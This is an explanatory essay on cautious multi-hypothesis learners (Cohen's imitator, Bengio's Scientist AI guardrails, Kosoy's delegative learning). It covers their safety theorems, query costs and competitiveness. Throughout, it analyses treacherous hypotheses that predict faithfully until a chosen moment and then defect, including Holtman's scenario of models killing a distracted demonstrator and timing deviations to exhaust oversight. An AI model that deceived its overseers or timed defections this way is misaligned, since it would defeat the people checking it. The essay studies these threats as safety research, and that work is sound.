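# Whether provably cautious multi-hypothesis learners can compete with standard deep learning

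## What these learners are and what competing would require

A multi-hypothesis learner is a machine-learning system that keeps several hypotheses at once, each a model that gives probabilities for what will happen or for what a particular person would do. It acts where the hypotheses agree, and stops or asks a person where they disagree. These learners interest AI safety researchers because theorems about idealised versions bound how much more likely a disaster becomes when the machine acts in a person's place. Yoshua Bengio argued in *AI Scientists* (2023) that the usual ways of training the most capable AI systems give no quantitative safety guarantee.

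Nobody can run the ideal learner, so a developer who wanted its safety guarantees would have to approximate it, probably pay for extra models, and perhaps pay people to answer the learner's questions. A rival using standard deep learning only needs to train one network before selling it. Whether a cautious learner could compete depends first on what standard training leaves out.

### How standard training settles on one model

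A neural network is a very large formula with adjustable numbers called weights. Training starts from random weights. The network makes predictions on a batch of examples, a loss function scores how wrong they are, and a procedure called gradient descent shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the score. After enough repetitions, the network fits the data. To turn it into a chatbot, developers add reinforcement learning, which TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy* compares to carrots and sticks. The network produces thousands of responses, and feedback on each one steers it towards the kind that earns a reward.

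This procedure does not check whether other sets of weights would have fitted the examples equally well, and often many would. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data, the examples that developers keep back for testing. The paper reports such predictors in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and medical genomics, and shows that they can behave very differently once deployed. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) measures underspecification by the number of ways to fit the data that give different predictions on data from a new distribution. Held-out data come from the same distribution as the training data, so a good test score does not distinguish these models.

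Suppose a company trains a system on 1,000 past decisions by the clerk who approves its invoices. In those records, every invoice from a listed supplier was for less than $5,000, and the clerk approved it. Every invoice from an unlisted supplier was for more, and she refused it. Two models of the clerk, "approve listed suppliers" and "approve anything under $5,000", both match all 1,000 decisions. If a listed supplier then sends an invoice for $80,000, the first model approves it and the second refuses it. Gradient descent might produce either model, and the random starting weights might determine which.

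*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a safety problem. If two explanations fit the data equally well and one of them predicts harm, a careful system should report a probability of harm that reflects both. Ordinary training objectives do not encourage this, because a network that relies entirely on one explanation scores just as well.

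### Keeping the alternatives

The standard way to keep several explanations is Bayes' rule. Each hypothesis h starts with a prior, the weight it has before the data, and ends with a posterior, the weight it has after them:

P(h | data) = P(data | h) × P(h) / P(data)

A hypothesis gains weight in proportion to the probability it gave to what happened. A common prior halves a hypothesis's weight for every extra bit needed to write it down. If the amount rule takes three bits more than the supplier rule, it starts with an eighth of the supplier rule's weight. The 1,000 old decisions don't change that ratio, because both rules predicted them equally well. So when the $80,000 invoice arrives, the posterior is 8/9 for the supplier rule and 1/9 for the amount rule.

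Suppose the learner can ask the clerk. She is the demonstrator, the person the learner imitates or turns to for help, and each decision it hands her is a query. Suppose also that each rule gives 99 percent probability to the decision it predicts. If she refuses the invoice, the supplier rule's weight is multiplied by 0.01 and the amount rule's by 0.99. The amount rule's share of the total weight then rises from 11 percent to about 93 percent, a change that the 1,000 records could not produce.

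Some proposals replace the clerk with a guardrail, a predictor that estimates the harm of a proposed action and blocks the action if the estimate exceeds a threshold. In Bengio's version, the estimate is an average over all hypotheses, weighted by posterior probability, and people choose the threshold. Before any query, that average gives about a 12 percent chance that the clerk would refuse the $80,000 payment. A guardrail with a 1 percent threshold for wrong payments would block the payment.

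Both designs assume realizability, meaning that the true hypothesis is among those considered and has positive prior weight. If the clerk actually approves whatever her manager has phoned her about, neither rule is right, and their agreement on a later invoice would be very weak evidence of what she would do.

A treacherous hypothesis would be worse than a mistaken one, because it would predict well until a chosen moment and then predict falsely to cause harm. The alignment researcher Abram Demski argues in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021) that a rich enough space of hypotheses contains some that amount to planners with goals of their own. A powerful search keeps only the hypotheses that score very well, and some of these planners will. Checking past accuracy would not expose a treacherous hypothesis, because its predictions are excellent until the chosen moment. A learner that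 requires its hypotheses to agree has a defence, since an honest hypothesis in the same group can disagree.

### What the proofs promise

"Provably cautious" means that a theorem, under stated assumptions, bounds how much likelier harmful events become when the learner acts. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) proves such a theorem for an imitator that acts only to the extent that its leading models of the demonstrator agree. Any event that would have been extremely unlikely had the demonstrator made every decision stays unlikely when the imitator is in charge. The imitator can start with no data, and it works in environments that never reset, whereas earlier theory covered only those that restart after each attempt. The theorem holds however bad the event might be.

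This result is a real achievement, but it is weaker than it may sound. The bound on the imitator's risk falls very slowly as the demonstrator's risk falls, roughly with the cube of a logarithm. If the demonstrator becomes a thousand times less likely to burn the building down, the bound falls by far less than a factor of a thousand. The bound also compares the imitator only with the demonstrator, so an imitator of a reckless demonstrator will be reckless too. The proof also requires that an action have the same effects whether the demonstrator or the imitator chose it.

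Cohen and colleagues' results require a set of models that includes the truth, which they call infeasible in many realistic contexts. The results also require a well-chosen setting for how many models to consult, and the researchers say they can offer no general guidance on choosing it. Cohen introduced the work on an alignment forum in 2021 under the title *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. When a commenter worried that a group of neural networks might all make the same mistake, Cohen agreed and said he claimed a solution only in theory, for idealised Bayesian reasoning.

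Guardrail proposals offer a different kind of guarantee. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. The argument does not cover misuse by people or honest mistakes caused by too little data or computation. It also measures safety against the posterior, so it does not cover hazards that the data do not reveal. LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded to build such a predictor under the name Scientist AI, calls the result "a formal case resting on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee".

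### Four costs

Caution alone is easy to achieve, because a learner that hands every decision to the demonstrator matches her perfectly. Cohen and colleagues note that such a learner would trivially satisfy their safety theorems, so they also had to prove that queries become rare. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, makes the same point about safety plans in general. Doing nothing is quite safe, but he rejects it because it doesn't change what would have happened anyway.

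So the interesting quantity is what the caution costs. Four things can be measured:

- training computation, the processing that it takes to produce the learner;
- computation per decision, the processing that it takes each time the learner acts;
- human answers, counted in queries and in the working time of the people who respond;
- lost capability, the tasks that the learner does worse or refuses to do.

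The overhead factor is the natural measure for any resource that can be counted in units. It is the amount the cautious learner uses divided by the amount a standard learner of equal ability uses. In Demski's example, requiring agreement among 100 hypotheses makes the learner 100 times slower than the single model underneath. The number of hypotheses a developer needs depends on how often the underlying method produces a safe one. Demski suggests a factor of around 10 if one training run in ten is safe, and around 10,000 if one in ten thousand is. Even these figures are optimistic, because ten independent runs, each with a 10 percent chance of being safe, include at least one safe model only about 65 percent of the time. Reaching 99 percent takes 44 runs.

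Costs should be compared at equal ability. If a cautious learner costs no more than a leading network but performs like a much smaller one, its cost should be compared with the smaller network's. If no budget would close the gap, no finite overhead factor can describe the lost capability. One commenter under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* raised this problem for imitation, arguing that an imitator cannot do much better than its demonstrator, so developers will have a massive incentive to drop imitation if any other method can produce superhuman systems.

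Consulting fewer hypotheses saves computation and leads to fewer disagreements, and therefore fewer queries, but it raises the risk that the true hypothesis is missing from the group.

Hubinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, divided competitiveness into two kinds. An approach is training competitive if a team with a reasonable lead could use its training procedure without losing that lead, and performance competitive if the finished product would do the jobs for which people want advanced AI. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) keeps the distinction but renames the first kind "implementation competitiveness". Training computation affects training competitiveness, while computation per decision and lost capability affect performance competitiveness. The need for human answers affects both. Standard deep learning gets most of its human feedback before release, but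 the imitator of Cohen and colleagues never finishes training. Although its queries become rarer, a customer may still have to answer them years later.

Hubinger's test sets no fixed limit on the overhead factor. A developer far ahead of its rivals could absorb a factor that would make a developer level with its rivals uncompetitive. The acceptable overhead also depends on what the cautious learner is for. According to The Logic, LawZero's immediate aim is a guardrail that attaches to other companies' models, and a full alternative to ChatGPT or Claude might come later. A guardrail doesn't have to win customers from the model it monitors. But TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* quotes Bengio as saying that a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, and if he is right, it cannot be both small and cheap to run.

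### Practical route or benchmark

Proponents see these learners as a practical route to safe advanced AI. Bengio grants that nobody can do the exact Bayesian calculation, but argues that a large network doesn't need to list every theory. It can learn to generate one theory at a time, with the right frequencies, while a second network learns to give the averaged answer directly. He holds that such networks converge on the correct Bayesian answers as they grow and train for longer. If so, more computation makes the system both more accurate and safer. By contrast, Bengio and colleagues (2025) cite evidence that current systems become more prone to deception with more computation.

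Proponents even hope that these learners might need much less real data than a network that learns everything from question-and-answer pairs. The rules of Go fit on a page, but playing Go well takes a large network. Similarly, a learner could first work out how the world operates, then practise on examples it generates itself. On this view, caution is largely a by-product of good prediction, and the overhead factor could be small.

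The rival view is that the theorems are a useful benchmark of ideal caution, but that no competitive developer will build the learners they describe. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued in the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* that training a neural network resembles a search for the single best hypothesis, and that efficient algorithms will probably run one hypothesis most of the time. Running all the others as well multiplies the computation needed for every decision. Hubinger went further in the same thread. He expects a local search such as gradient descent to beat any survey of the whole space of hypotheses given the same amount of computation, however large, so developers will choose the local search. He thinks most of the danger comes from the ways gradient descent falls short of perfect Bayesian reasoning, which the proofs do not cover.

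Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of learning, replied that there is no sharp line between Bayesian reasoning and deep learning, because any effective learning algorithm has to approximate Bayesian reasoning in some measurable sense. She suggested that developers might get something like the top few hypotheses by training from many random starting points. Hubinger agreed that this was progress, but he expected networks from the same training process to be highly correlated, in which case a developer might learn little more from a hundred of them than from one. Neither had evidence from a large-scale trial. Four years later, Bengio and colleagues wrote that their inference methods had still been tried only on narrow problems, with networks far smaller than the leading ones. LawZero (2026) has since announced that it will use computing resources donated by Nvidia to train and evaluate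 the core components of Scientist AI at scale.

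## How the learner decides whether to act or ask

A learner that acts when its hypotheses agree and asks when they disagree needs rules for which hypotheses count and how much disagreement should make it ask. In the imitator that Cohen and colleagues described in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2022, a single number, α, determines both.

Each hypothesis in Cohen and colleagues' algorithm is a model of the demonstrator that uses the full history of actions and observations to assign a probability to each action she might take next. The models can therefore represent a demonstrator who changes her habits over time or acts partly at random. The learner only needs to predict her, so it doesn't have to model the environment. The list of models may be infinite. They suggest, for example, every program that computes her choices in linear time, meaning that its running time grows in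 proportion to the length of its input. Shorter programs get more prior weight.

### From posterior to action

For each decision, the learner goes through five steps:

1. Rank the models by posterior weight, so that w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ w₃ and so on.
2. Form the top set, the models that count for this decision. The nth model belongs to it if wₙ ≥ α × (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ).
3. Give each action a the lowest probability that any model in the top set gives it, m(a).
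4. Take action a with probability m(a). These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the learner queries the demonstrator with the probability left over, θ = 1 − Σ m(a).
5. After a query, carry out the demonstrator's choice. Multiply each model's weight by the probability it gave to that choice, then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.

The learner updates only on the demonstrator's choices. Its own actions give it no evidence about her, since it picked them using the models it already had.

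Suppose the learner has three models of the clerk who approves invoices, and a new invoice arrives.

| Model | Posterior | Running total | Posterior ÷ running total | P(approve) | P(refuse) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.375 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

If α is 0.1, all three models are in the top set, because every ratio in the fourth column is at least 0.1. The lowest probability for "approve" is 0.1, from model 3, and the lowest for "refuse" is also 0.1, from model 1. So the learner approves with probability 0.1, refuses with probability 0.1 and asks the clerk with probability 0.8. If α is 0.25, model 3 drops out, because its ratio is 0.2. The lowest probabilities are now 0.8 for "approve" and 0.1 for "refuse", so the learner asks with probability 0.1.

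An ordinary Bayesian imitator would average the three models instead. It would approve with probability 0.71, refuse with probability 0.29, and never ask. If model 1 is true, the clerk refuses 10 percent of such invoices, and the imitator refuses them almost three times as often.

Suppose α is 0.1, the learner asks, and the clerk approves the invoice. The posteriors become about 0.63, 0.34 and 0.03. Model 3 drops out of the top set, and the chance of a query on the next similar invoice falls from 0.8 to 0.1. If she rejects the invoice instead, model 3 has the highest posterior, about 0.62, all three models stay in the set, and the chance of a query remains 0.8.

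A model that drops out of the top set can return. With α at 0.25, model 3 starts outside the set, but a single refusal from the clerk would make it the top model. However, the learner now asks only one time in ten, so if model 3 is true, evidence against the other two models will arrive slowly. In the meantime, the learner will approve most of these invoices without asking, when the clerk would have approved one in ten.

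Cohen and colleagues tested the rule on an invented travel agency, where a demonstrator picks restaurants for three clients. For each request, she specifies four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. A model of her is a list of 12 probabilities, one for each client and feature. Each probability is 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so there are 531,441 models. The researchers set α to 10⁻¹⁴, so models with very little support still counted. After 1,000 steps of one run, the best-supported model gave a certain combination of features for the second client a probability of 22 percent. The learner instead used 11 percent, which came from a model with about a four-millionth of the best-supported model's weight.

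The bad event in this example is a client quitting, which happens when some wrong set of probabilities explains the restaurants recommended so far more than 100 times as well as the right set does. No client quit in 20 runs of 32,768 steps each. This is encouraging, but the researchers had made sure that the true demonstrator was among the 531,441 models, so the trial tested the rule only when its main assumption held.

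### Why one true model is enough

For each action, the learner uses the lowest probability that any model in the top set assigns to it. So if the true model is in the set, the learner never takes an action on its own with a higher probability than the true model gives that action, regardless of how many other models are in the set or how much weight they have.

Suppose nine of the ten models in the top set are treacherous, and all nine assign a probability of one to the clerk wiring the company's savings abroad next. The tenth is the true model, which assigns that action a probability of zero. A vote among the models would favor the transfer, and an average probably would too. Under the minimum rule, the transfer gets a probability of zero because of the true model, and every other action gets zero because of the other nine, so the learner is certain to ask. The clerk does something else,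 and the nine treacherous models immediately lose all their weight.

Treacherous models can still have some influence by pushing probabilities down. Suppose the clerk is equally likely to pay an invoice today or tomorrow, and a false model assigns probability 1 to tomorrow. The learner then schedules payment for tomorrow with probability 0.5 and otherwise asks her. When asked, she picks tomorrow half the time, so the total probability of paying tomorrow rises from 0.5 to 0.75. In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Cohen described this sort of nudge as the most a treacherous model could achieve if the true model never leaves the top set. The false model loses all its weight, however, if the clerk answers "today".

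The size of this effect is easy to bound. If the demonstrator would take action a with probability p(a), the total probability of that action under the imitator is

m(a) + θ × p(a) ≤ (1 + θ) × p(a)

because m(a) is never more than p(a). So for any single decision, the imitator is at most twice as likely as the demonstrator to bring about a given action. If she would never take it, neither will the imitator.

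### What the theorem covers

A factor of two for each decision could become a factor of 2ᵗ over t decisions. The factor (1 + θ) is close to 1 when the learner seldom asks, so Cohen and colleagues needed to show that queries become rare to get a better result over long runs. Their proof of this makes the main theorem possible.

Take any bad event B that might occur within t decisions. Let p be its probability if the demonstrator makes every decision, w the prior weight of the true model, and |A| the number of available actions. Let E mean that the true model stays in the top set throughout. Then, under the imitator,

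P(B and E) ≤ t²s / [ln(t²s/27p) − 3 ln ln(1 + (t²s/27p)^(1/3))]³

where s = |A| × (24/w + 12) / α³.

As p shrinks towards zero, so does the bound, and nobody has to define harm in advance.

Cohen and colleagues assume realizability and that actions have the same effects whoever chose them. They also require that the demonstrator's behaviour not depend on who made the earlier decisions. A clerk who grew careless because the machine usually handles the invoices would break this condition. The theorem concerns only the actions the learner chooses. As one commenter in the 2021 discussion pointed out, it doesn't cover harm that a hypothesis causes through the physical side effects of running it.

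With realistic numbers, the bound is extremely loose. For two actions, a true model with a prior weight of 0.1, an α of 0.01 and 1,000 decisions, the bound is below 100 percent only if the demonstrator's probability of causing the event is below roughly 10⁻³⁴⁶⁰⁰. The crude doubling argument gives a much tighter bound here, since 2¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 10³⁰¹. With these settings, the theorem's bound becomes tighter only after about 1.5 billion decisions. So the theorem proves that a guarantee exists in the long run, but a developer couldn't use it to certify a product.

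The algorithm may well be safer than the proof shows. Cohen wrote in 2021 that he and his co-authors felt the bounds could be much tighter. When a commenter asked whether the imitator's risk of catastrophe could stay within a small percentage of the demonstrator's, he thought it could, though he had no proof. He was 75 percent confident that the gap was a weakness of the proof technique and not of the algorithm.

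The theorem doesn't cover the case in which the true model drops out of the top set. Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of this ever happening is at most α/w. The true model can lose weight through bad luck, for instance when the clerk does something she does only one time in fifty. But the inverse of its posterior never rises on average, so the chance that this inverse ever grows a thousandfold is at most one in a thousand. As long as the true model's posterior is at least α, it meets the condition in step 2, because the running total can't exceed 1.

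The full guarantee is therefore the theorem's bound plus α/w. In the example with a prior weight of 0.1 and an α of 0.01, α/w alone is 10 percent. To reduce it to one in a million, a developer would have to set α a million times smaller than w. But s grows with the cube of 1/α, and the bound on the expected number of queries in a run of fixed length grows with the cube root of s, so each tenfold reduction in α makes s a thousand times larger and the bound ten times larger.

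### How small α has to be

The value of α also limits the size of the top set. The nth-largest weight can't be more than the average of the n largest, which is 1/n of their total, so the top set never contains more than 1/α models. With α at 0.0001, for example, the learner consults at most 10,000 models, however many it started with.

Koen Holtman, an AI safety researcher, used this limit to build a counterexample in the 2021 discussion. In his story, the demonstrator works alone with the machine and keeps a big hammer ready to smash it if it misbehaves. Every false model of the demonstrator is a planner with its own goal. The planners all predict the world well, so they know about the hammer and choose exactly the actions the demonstrator expects to see. They also foresee a moment when the demonstrator will be too distracted to use the hammer. At that moment they all choose the same action,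 killing the demonstrator, and their plans differ only afterward.

Holtman then gave a numerical example. Suppose there are 10¹⁰ models with equal prior weights, and α is 10⁻⁴. Since all the models have made the same predictions so far, their posteriors are still equal. The nth model in the ranking has exactly 1/n of the running total, so the top set contains 10⁴ models. The algorithm breaks ties arbitrarily, so the true model has a one-in-a-million chance of being in the set. At the critical step, the 10,000 models in the set almost certainly all predict the killing, so the machine kills the demonstrator without querying.

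Cohen's answer was that α must be small enough. In this example the true model's weight is 10⁻¹⁰, so an α of 10⁻⁴ is a million times too large and the theorems don't apply. If α is 10⁻¹¹, all 10¹⁰ models are in the top set. The true model assigns the killing a probability of zero, so the learner asks and the demonstrator survives. Queries may have been rare until then, but they are, in Cohen's words, "well-timed", because the learner asks whenever a treacherous model in the set differs from the true one.

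Holtman accepted this and now agreed that the approach provably solves the problem, at least when α is smaller than one divided by the number of models. He attributed this to the form of the condition in step 2. A rule that kept the leading models until they held 99 percent of the weight would have left out 100 million of his 10 billion models, possibly including the true one.

He also described what happens after the killing. Each query now goes to a dead demonstrator and returns no action. The learner treats this as evidence and lowers the weight of every model that predicted something else. Eventually it settles on a model of a person who had always intended to be killed, and it does nothing from then on. Formally, the learner has converged on the demonstrator's behaviour. I think this is the most instructive part of the example, because it shows that convergence alone is no protection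 if the learner's actions can change what there is to imitate.

In the same discussion, Hubinger raised a related worry that deceptive models might copy the true model perfectly until the learner stopped consulting that model, and then all defect together. Cohen replied that this would never happen if α was low enough, and would happen quickly if α was too high. Models that make identical predictions keep the same relative weights, so deceptive models can't gain weight relative to the true model by copying it for longer. Whether the true model is in the top set depends on its prior, the demonstrator's answers and α.

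Cohen and colleagues recommend setting α a few orders of magnitude below the true model's prior weight, but nobody knows that weight, so the developer has to guess it. Christiano guessed in the discussion that the correct model of a human demonstrator has a prior probability below 2 to the power of −10¹⁴, and α would have to be smaller still.

One remedy is for the learner to begin with a long run of queries and use the resulting posterior as its new prior. If half the models confidently predict one action and half predict another, a single answer nearly doubles the true model's weight, and a larger α becomes safe. This works badly when many models agree with the true one almost all the time and each departs from it at a different moment, as treacherous models may do.

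The other remedy is to choose a prior that favours the true model over the treacherous ones. Holtman doubted that a preference for short programs would do this, since many goals can be written in fewer bits than the demonstrator's real goal. No choice of α helps if the true model is missing from the list, which is a serious possibility with neural networks.

### Two other rules

Kosoy commented that her own delegative reinforcement learning uses exactly this method of asking for help when plausible models disagree. Like the imitator, her learner can hand any decision to an adviser, but it has the more ambitious aim of earning nearly as much reward as possible, which the adviser may not manage. It must do so while avoiding traps, which are mistakes it could never recover from.

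That ambition requires stronger assumptions about the adviser. In Kosoy's original version, the adviser never takes an unsafe action and always takes the best one with at least some minimum probability. Any action the adviser takes even once must therefore be safe in that situation. But an adviser who falls into a trap one time in a billion breaks the first assumption, and Kosoy confirmed in the 2021 discussion that her theorem then puts no limit on the learner's chance of falling in.

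She said that the result extends easily to an adviser who is occasionally unsafe, as long as unsafe actions are much rarer than the best action, and that a related version doesn't require any probability to be exactly zero. But the developer has to know these probabilities to get the best performance guarantee. Cohen's imitator needs only a guess at the true model's prior weight, regardless of how many traps there are or how likely the demonstrator is to fall into each, but it offers no guarantee of doing better than the demonstrator.

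The other rule needs no demonstrator. In Bengio's *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, the hypotheses are theories of how the world works, and the machine rejects an action if any plausible theory predicts that it would cause major harm.

If the true theory is among the plausible ones and predicts harm, then at least one plausible theory predicts harm. So if a thorough search finds no plausible theory that predicts harm, the action is safe. In 2024, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues published formal bounds based on this idea, in which the risk under the worst plausible hypothesis is an upper bound on the unknown true risk.

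Bengio makes the search concrete by multiplying each theory's posterior weight by the probability of harm it predicts and rejecting the action if any product exceeds a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.001 and no product exceeds it. If the true theory has a posterior weight of 0.05, the real probability of harm is at most 0.001/0.05, or 2 percent. If its weight is only 0.0005, the calculated limit is 200 percent, which is useless. Like α, the threshold has to be well below the true theory's weight, which the developer doesn't know.

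Cohen's imitator needs no definition of harm, because it asks whenever its models of the demonstrator disagree, even if the disagreement is harmless. Bengio's rule ignores harmless disagreements, but somebody has to specify what counts as harm. He thinks a machine would too easily overfit labelled examples, so he would have it infer what harm means from human culture as a whole, perhaps guided by a document such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

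The two designs also differ in how they correct false alarms. When a false model disagrees with the others in Cohen's imitator, the learner may ask the demonstrator, whose answer tends to lower that model's weight. Bengio is fairly relaxed about false theories that predict harm, since they only make the machine too cautious, and he regards a missing true theory as the serious danger. But rejecting an action produces no answer that could correct a false theory, so one that fits all the existing data can block the same useful action every time somebody proposes it.

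## How many questions the learner must ask

How many queries the learner needs depends largely on whether its wrong models err on the same decisions. A single answer can eliminate several models that disagree with the true one on the same decision, but the learner may need a separate query for each model if they err on different decisions.

Cohen and colleagues prove a limit on queries for their imitator. Take the probability θ that it asks on each decision, cube it, and add up the cubes over an endless run. The expected total is at most

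s = |A| × (24/w + 12) / α³

which is the same s that appears in their theorem about bad events, with |A| the number of actions and w the prior weight of the true model. In technical terms, the query probability converges to zero in mean cube. Queries may never stop entirely, but they have to become rarer, or the sum would be infinite. A learner that asked with probability 1/√t on decision t would satisfy the theorem. It would ask about 2,000 times in the first million decisions and about 2,000 more in the next three million.

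Over t decisions, the theorem limits the expected number of queries to the cube root of t²s. With two actions, a w of 0.1 and an α of 0.01, this limit falls below t only after about 500 million decisions. Until then, the theorem allows the learner to ask every time. The limit also rises quickly as the true model's prior, w, shrinks. Since α has to be below w, s grows at least with the fourth power of 1/w, so a prior ten times smaller makes s at least 10,000 times larger and the limit on queries about 22 times larger. Cohen and colleagues call this a weakness of their approach, and they don't know whether a better rate is possible.

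### Christiano's worst case

The mistake bound for ordinary Bayesian prediction is much smaller. Suppose a learner has a million equally weighted models, each of which makes definite predictions, and it always predicts what the majority of them predict. Every mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining models, so the learner makes at most about 20 mistakes, which is the base-2 logarithm of 1/w. A learner that relies on its single best model could make a mistake for each wrong model, or nearly a million, which is about 1/w. Cohen and colleagues note that their bound resembles this larger one.

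In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Christiano argued that a cautious learner can't, in general, keep the number of questions logarithmic in the number of models. His example has N models of a human, only one of them true, and N potentially catastrophic decisions. On one decision, all the false models recommend the same disastrous action. On each of the others, a different false model recommends against the correct action and the rest recommend it.

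With 1,000 models, the learner starts with 999 that make the same prediction and one that makes a different one. The outlier is usually wrong, and the demonstrator's answer eliminates it. But at some point the outlier is the true model. The learner can't tell in advance when that will be, so it has to keep asking, possibly until it has eliminated the false models one at a time. The number of queries therefore grows with N, or 1/w, and would be absurdly large with the tiny prior that Christiano had guessed for the correct model of a human.

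Cohen thought the example was preposterous as a picture of the real world. Suppose the learner first observed a paragraph of his comment. He expected that at least half of the models with more prior weight than the true one would have predicted something else, so this one observation would eliminate them. As long as this continued, the number of queries would grow only logarithmically. If this phase ever ended, the remaining rivals would all be treacherous models, able to predict the demonstrator well but erring on purpose. The true model's share of the weight would then depend on how it compared with them, and would be far larger than its original prior.

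The trial with the invented travel agency is consistent with this. The learner asked an average of 487 questions in each run of 32,768 steps. Clients requested a restaurant on about three-eighths of the steps, so the demonstrator handled about 4 percent of the requests. Asking one question for each false model would have taken 531,440 questions. But the false models in this trial were easy to detect because they were wrong in the same way throughout, and none was treacherous.

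Christiano accepted that the number of questions would be logarithmic "for a while". He objected that the theorem is then not much help, because the system's safety depends on a step nobody has analysed. He also argued that the logarithmic phase must end if there are any treacherous models at all. Cohen agreed that the step was worth formalising, but suspected that a formal version might just restate his argument in symbols and call it "Assumption 2".

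### Kosoy's bound

Kosoy sketched a learner whose number of queries depends on how common treacherous hypotheses are. She assumed two actions, 0 and 1, and that every hypothesis makes a definite prediction. The developer must also know an upper bound ε on the total prior weight of the treacherous hypotheses and a lower bound δ on the prior of the true hypothesis.

The learner discards every hypothesis with a prior below δ. For each decision, it adds up the prior weights of the surviving hypotheses that predict 0, giving p₀, and of those that predict 1, giving p₁. Then it follows three rules:

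- If p₀ > p₁ + ε, or if p₁ = 0, choose 0.
- If p₁ > p₀ + ε, or if p₀ = 0, choose 1.
- Otherwise, ask the demonstrator and discard every hypothesis that predicted the wrong answer.

Treacherous hypotheses can add at most ε to either side, so if 0 leads by more than ε, it would still lead with the honest hypotheses alone.

To count the queries, start with a total weight of 1. While the surviving weight is far above ε, the learner asks only when the two sides are nearly tied, so each answer eliminates about half of the weight. Getting down to ε takes about log₂(1/ε) queries. After that, each answer eliminates at least one hypothesis. Every hypothesis weighs at least δ, so only about ε/δ of them are left. The total is roughly

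log₂(1/ε) + ε/δ

If ε is 10⁻⁴ and δ is 10⁻⁶, the first term is about 13 and the second is 100, for a total of about 113 queries. With a million hypotheses of equal weight, a learner that asked at every disagreement might need 999,999 queries.

Kosoy's learner asks so few questions because it can overrule a minority of its hypotheses. When the true hypothesis is in that minority, the learner acts wrongly and never finds out, because it gets feedback only when it asks. Kosoy assumes that these errors are safe because no treacherous hypothesis caused them. In an earlier comment, she had called a similar assumption "cheating", since a series of actions can be dangerous even if each one comes from a different harmless hypothesis. She also assumes that asking is always safe, which Christiano questioned because many cautious systems might all stop to ask at the same moment.

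He agreed that the sketch settles the number of queries for a Bayesian predictor and a deterministic human. For a human who acts partly at random, he guessed that the second term would become (ε/δ)², because a treacherous hypothesis could shift probabilities slightly and be much harder to catch. In the example, that would turn 100 queries into 10,000. Cohen was less sure that the result would extend to random behaviour, because probabilities of error can shrink towards zero and still add up to infinity, which can't happen when every probability is 0 or 1.

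Stricter safety targets also require more queries. If a developer wants the imitator's risk of catastrophe to be at most 1 percent above the demonstrator's, instead of 10 percent, Christiano estimated that the learner would need at least ten times as many. Cohen doubted that anyone could improve on that rate, though he hadn't ruled it out.

### How large the ratio might be

Christiano thought there was a significant chance that ε/δ is 2¹⁰⁰ or more, which would require at least about 10³⁰ queries. A demonstrator answering a billion queries per second would need about 40 trillion years to answer that many. The same ratio could multiply the computation needed for each decision.

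His argument assumes a prior that favours short descriptions, under which a hypothesis 100 bits longer than another has 2¹⁰⁰ times less weight. If models of a human take a trillion bits to write down, 100 bits is a tiny difference. He said it would be surprising if the shortest honest model and the shortest treacherous one differed in length by less than that.

Cohen's best guess was that the honest model is shorter than the treacherous one. A treacherous model has to predict what the demonstrator would really do and also compute when and how to deviate. The part that predicts the demonstrator could serve as a model on its own, and it should be simpler than the whole.

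But part of a program can be longer than the program that produces it. Christiano's example was a short program that runs another program, treats its output as a third program, and runs that. The final program might be an enormous simulation of a human. Cohen could reply that whatever reasoning a treacherous model uses to compress the human could be moved into the honest model too. Christiano thought moving that reasoning was the hard part of the whole problem. If it worked, developers could use the simplest model and wouldn't need a cautious learner. Cohen said this was his main view, and that he worked on treacherous models in case it was wrong.

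Cohen then pointed out that weight alone doesn't determine the number of queries. A single treacherous model with a thousand times the true model's weight still takes only one query to stop. Christiano replied that if one treacherous model is 100 bits shorter than the honest model, there must be about 2¹⁰⁰ treacherous models shorter than the honest one, since anyone could pad the short one with meaningless bits. But padded copies all behave identically, so one answer would eliminate all of them. Christiano mentioned that the extra bits could also be useful, and this is the real threat, because 100 bits are enough to give each of 2¹⁰⁰ models a different moment to deviate.

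Kosoy was more optimistic about the ratio. One kind of treacherous hypothesis describes a simulated universe whose inhabitants predict the learner's data to gain influence over it. She first argued that if such hypotheses greatly outweighed the truth, people would probably already be living in a malign simulation, and AI would be a minor problem by comparison. She later withdrew this argument. An honest hypothesis needs bits to specify where in the universe the learner's data come from. A simulation hypothesis needs fewer bits for this, because its inhabitants would look for exactly the places where an attack would gain them influence.

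Kosoy proposed a prior that does not penalize hypotheses for the bits they use to locate the learner, up to a large limit, so that the simulators lose their advantage. Christiano found this frightening because an attacker might exploit any remaining flaw in the prior. Kosoy answered that most flaws would affect ε and δ in much the same way and leave their ratio unchanged. Neither had an estimate of the ratio for any actual prior, and Kosoy conceded that determining ε and δ would not be easy.

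### Whether treacherous hypotheses would err at different times

The learner can stop a thousand treacherous hypotheses with one query if they all deviate on the same day, but it needs a thousand queries if each deviates on a different day.

Cohen expected many of the treacherous models to pick the same days, because some moments offer far more influence over the world than others. Spreading out would help the treacherous models as a group by using up the demonstrator's time, but a model that chose a worse moment for the group's sake would gain nothing from it. Economists call this kind of shared benefit a public good, and self-interested agents tend to provide too little of it.

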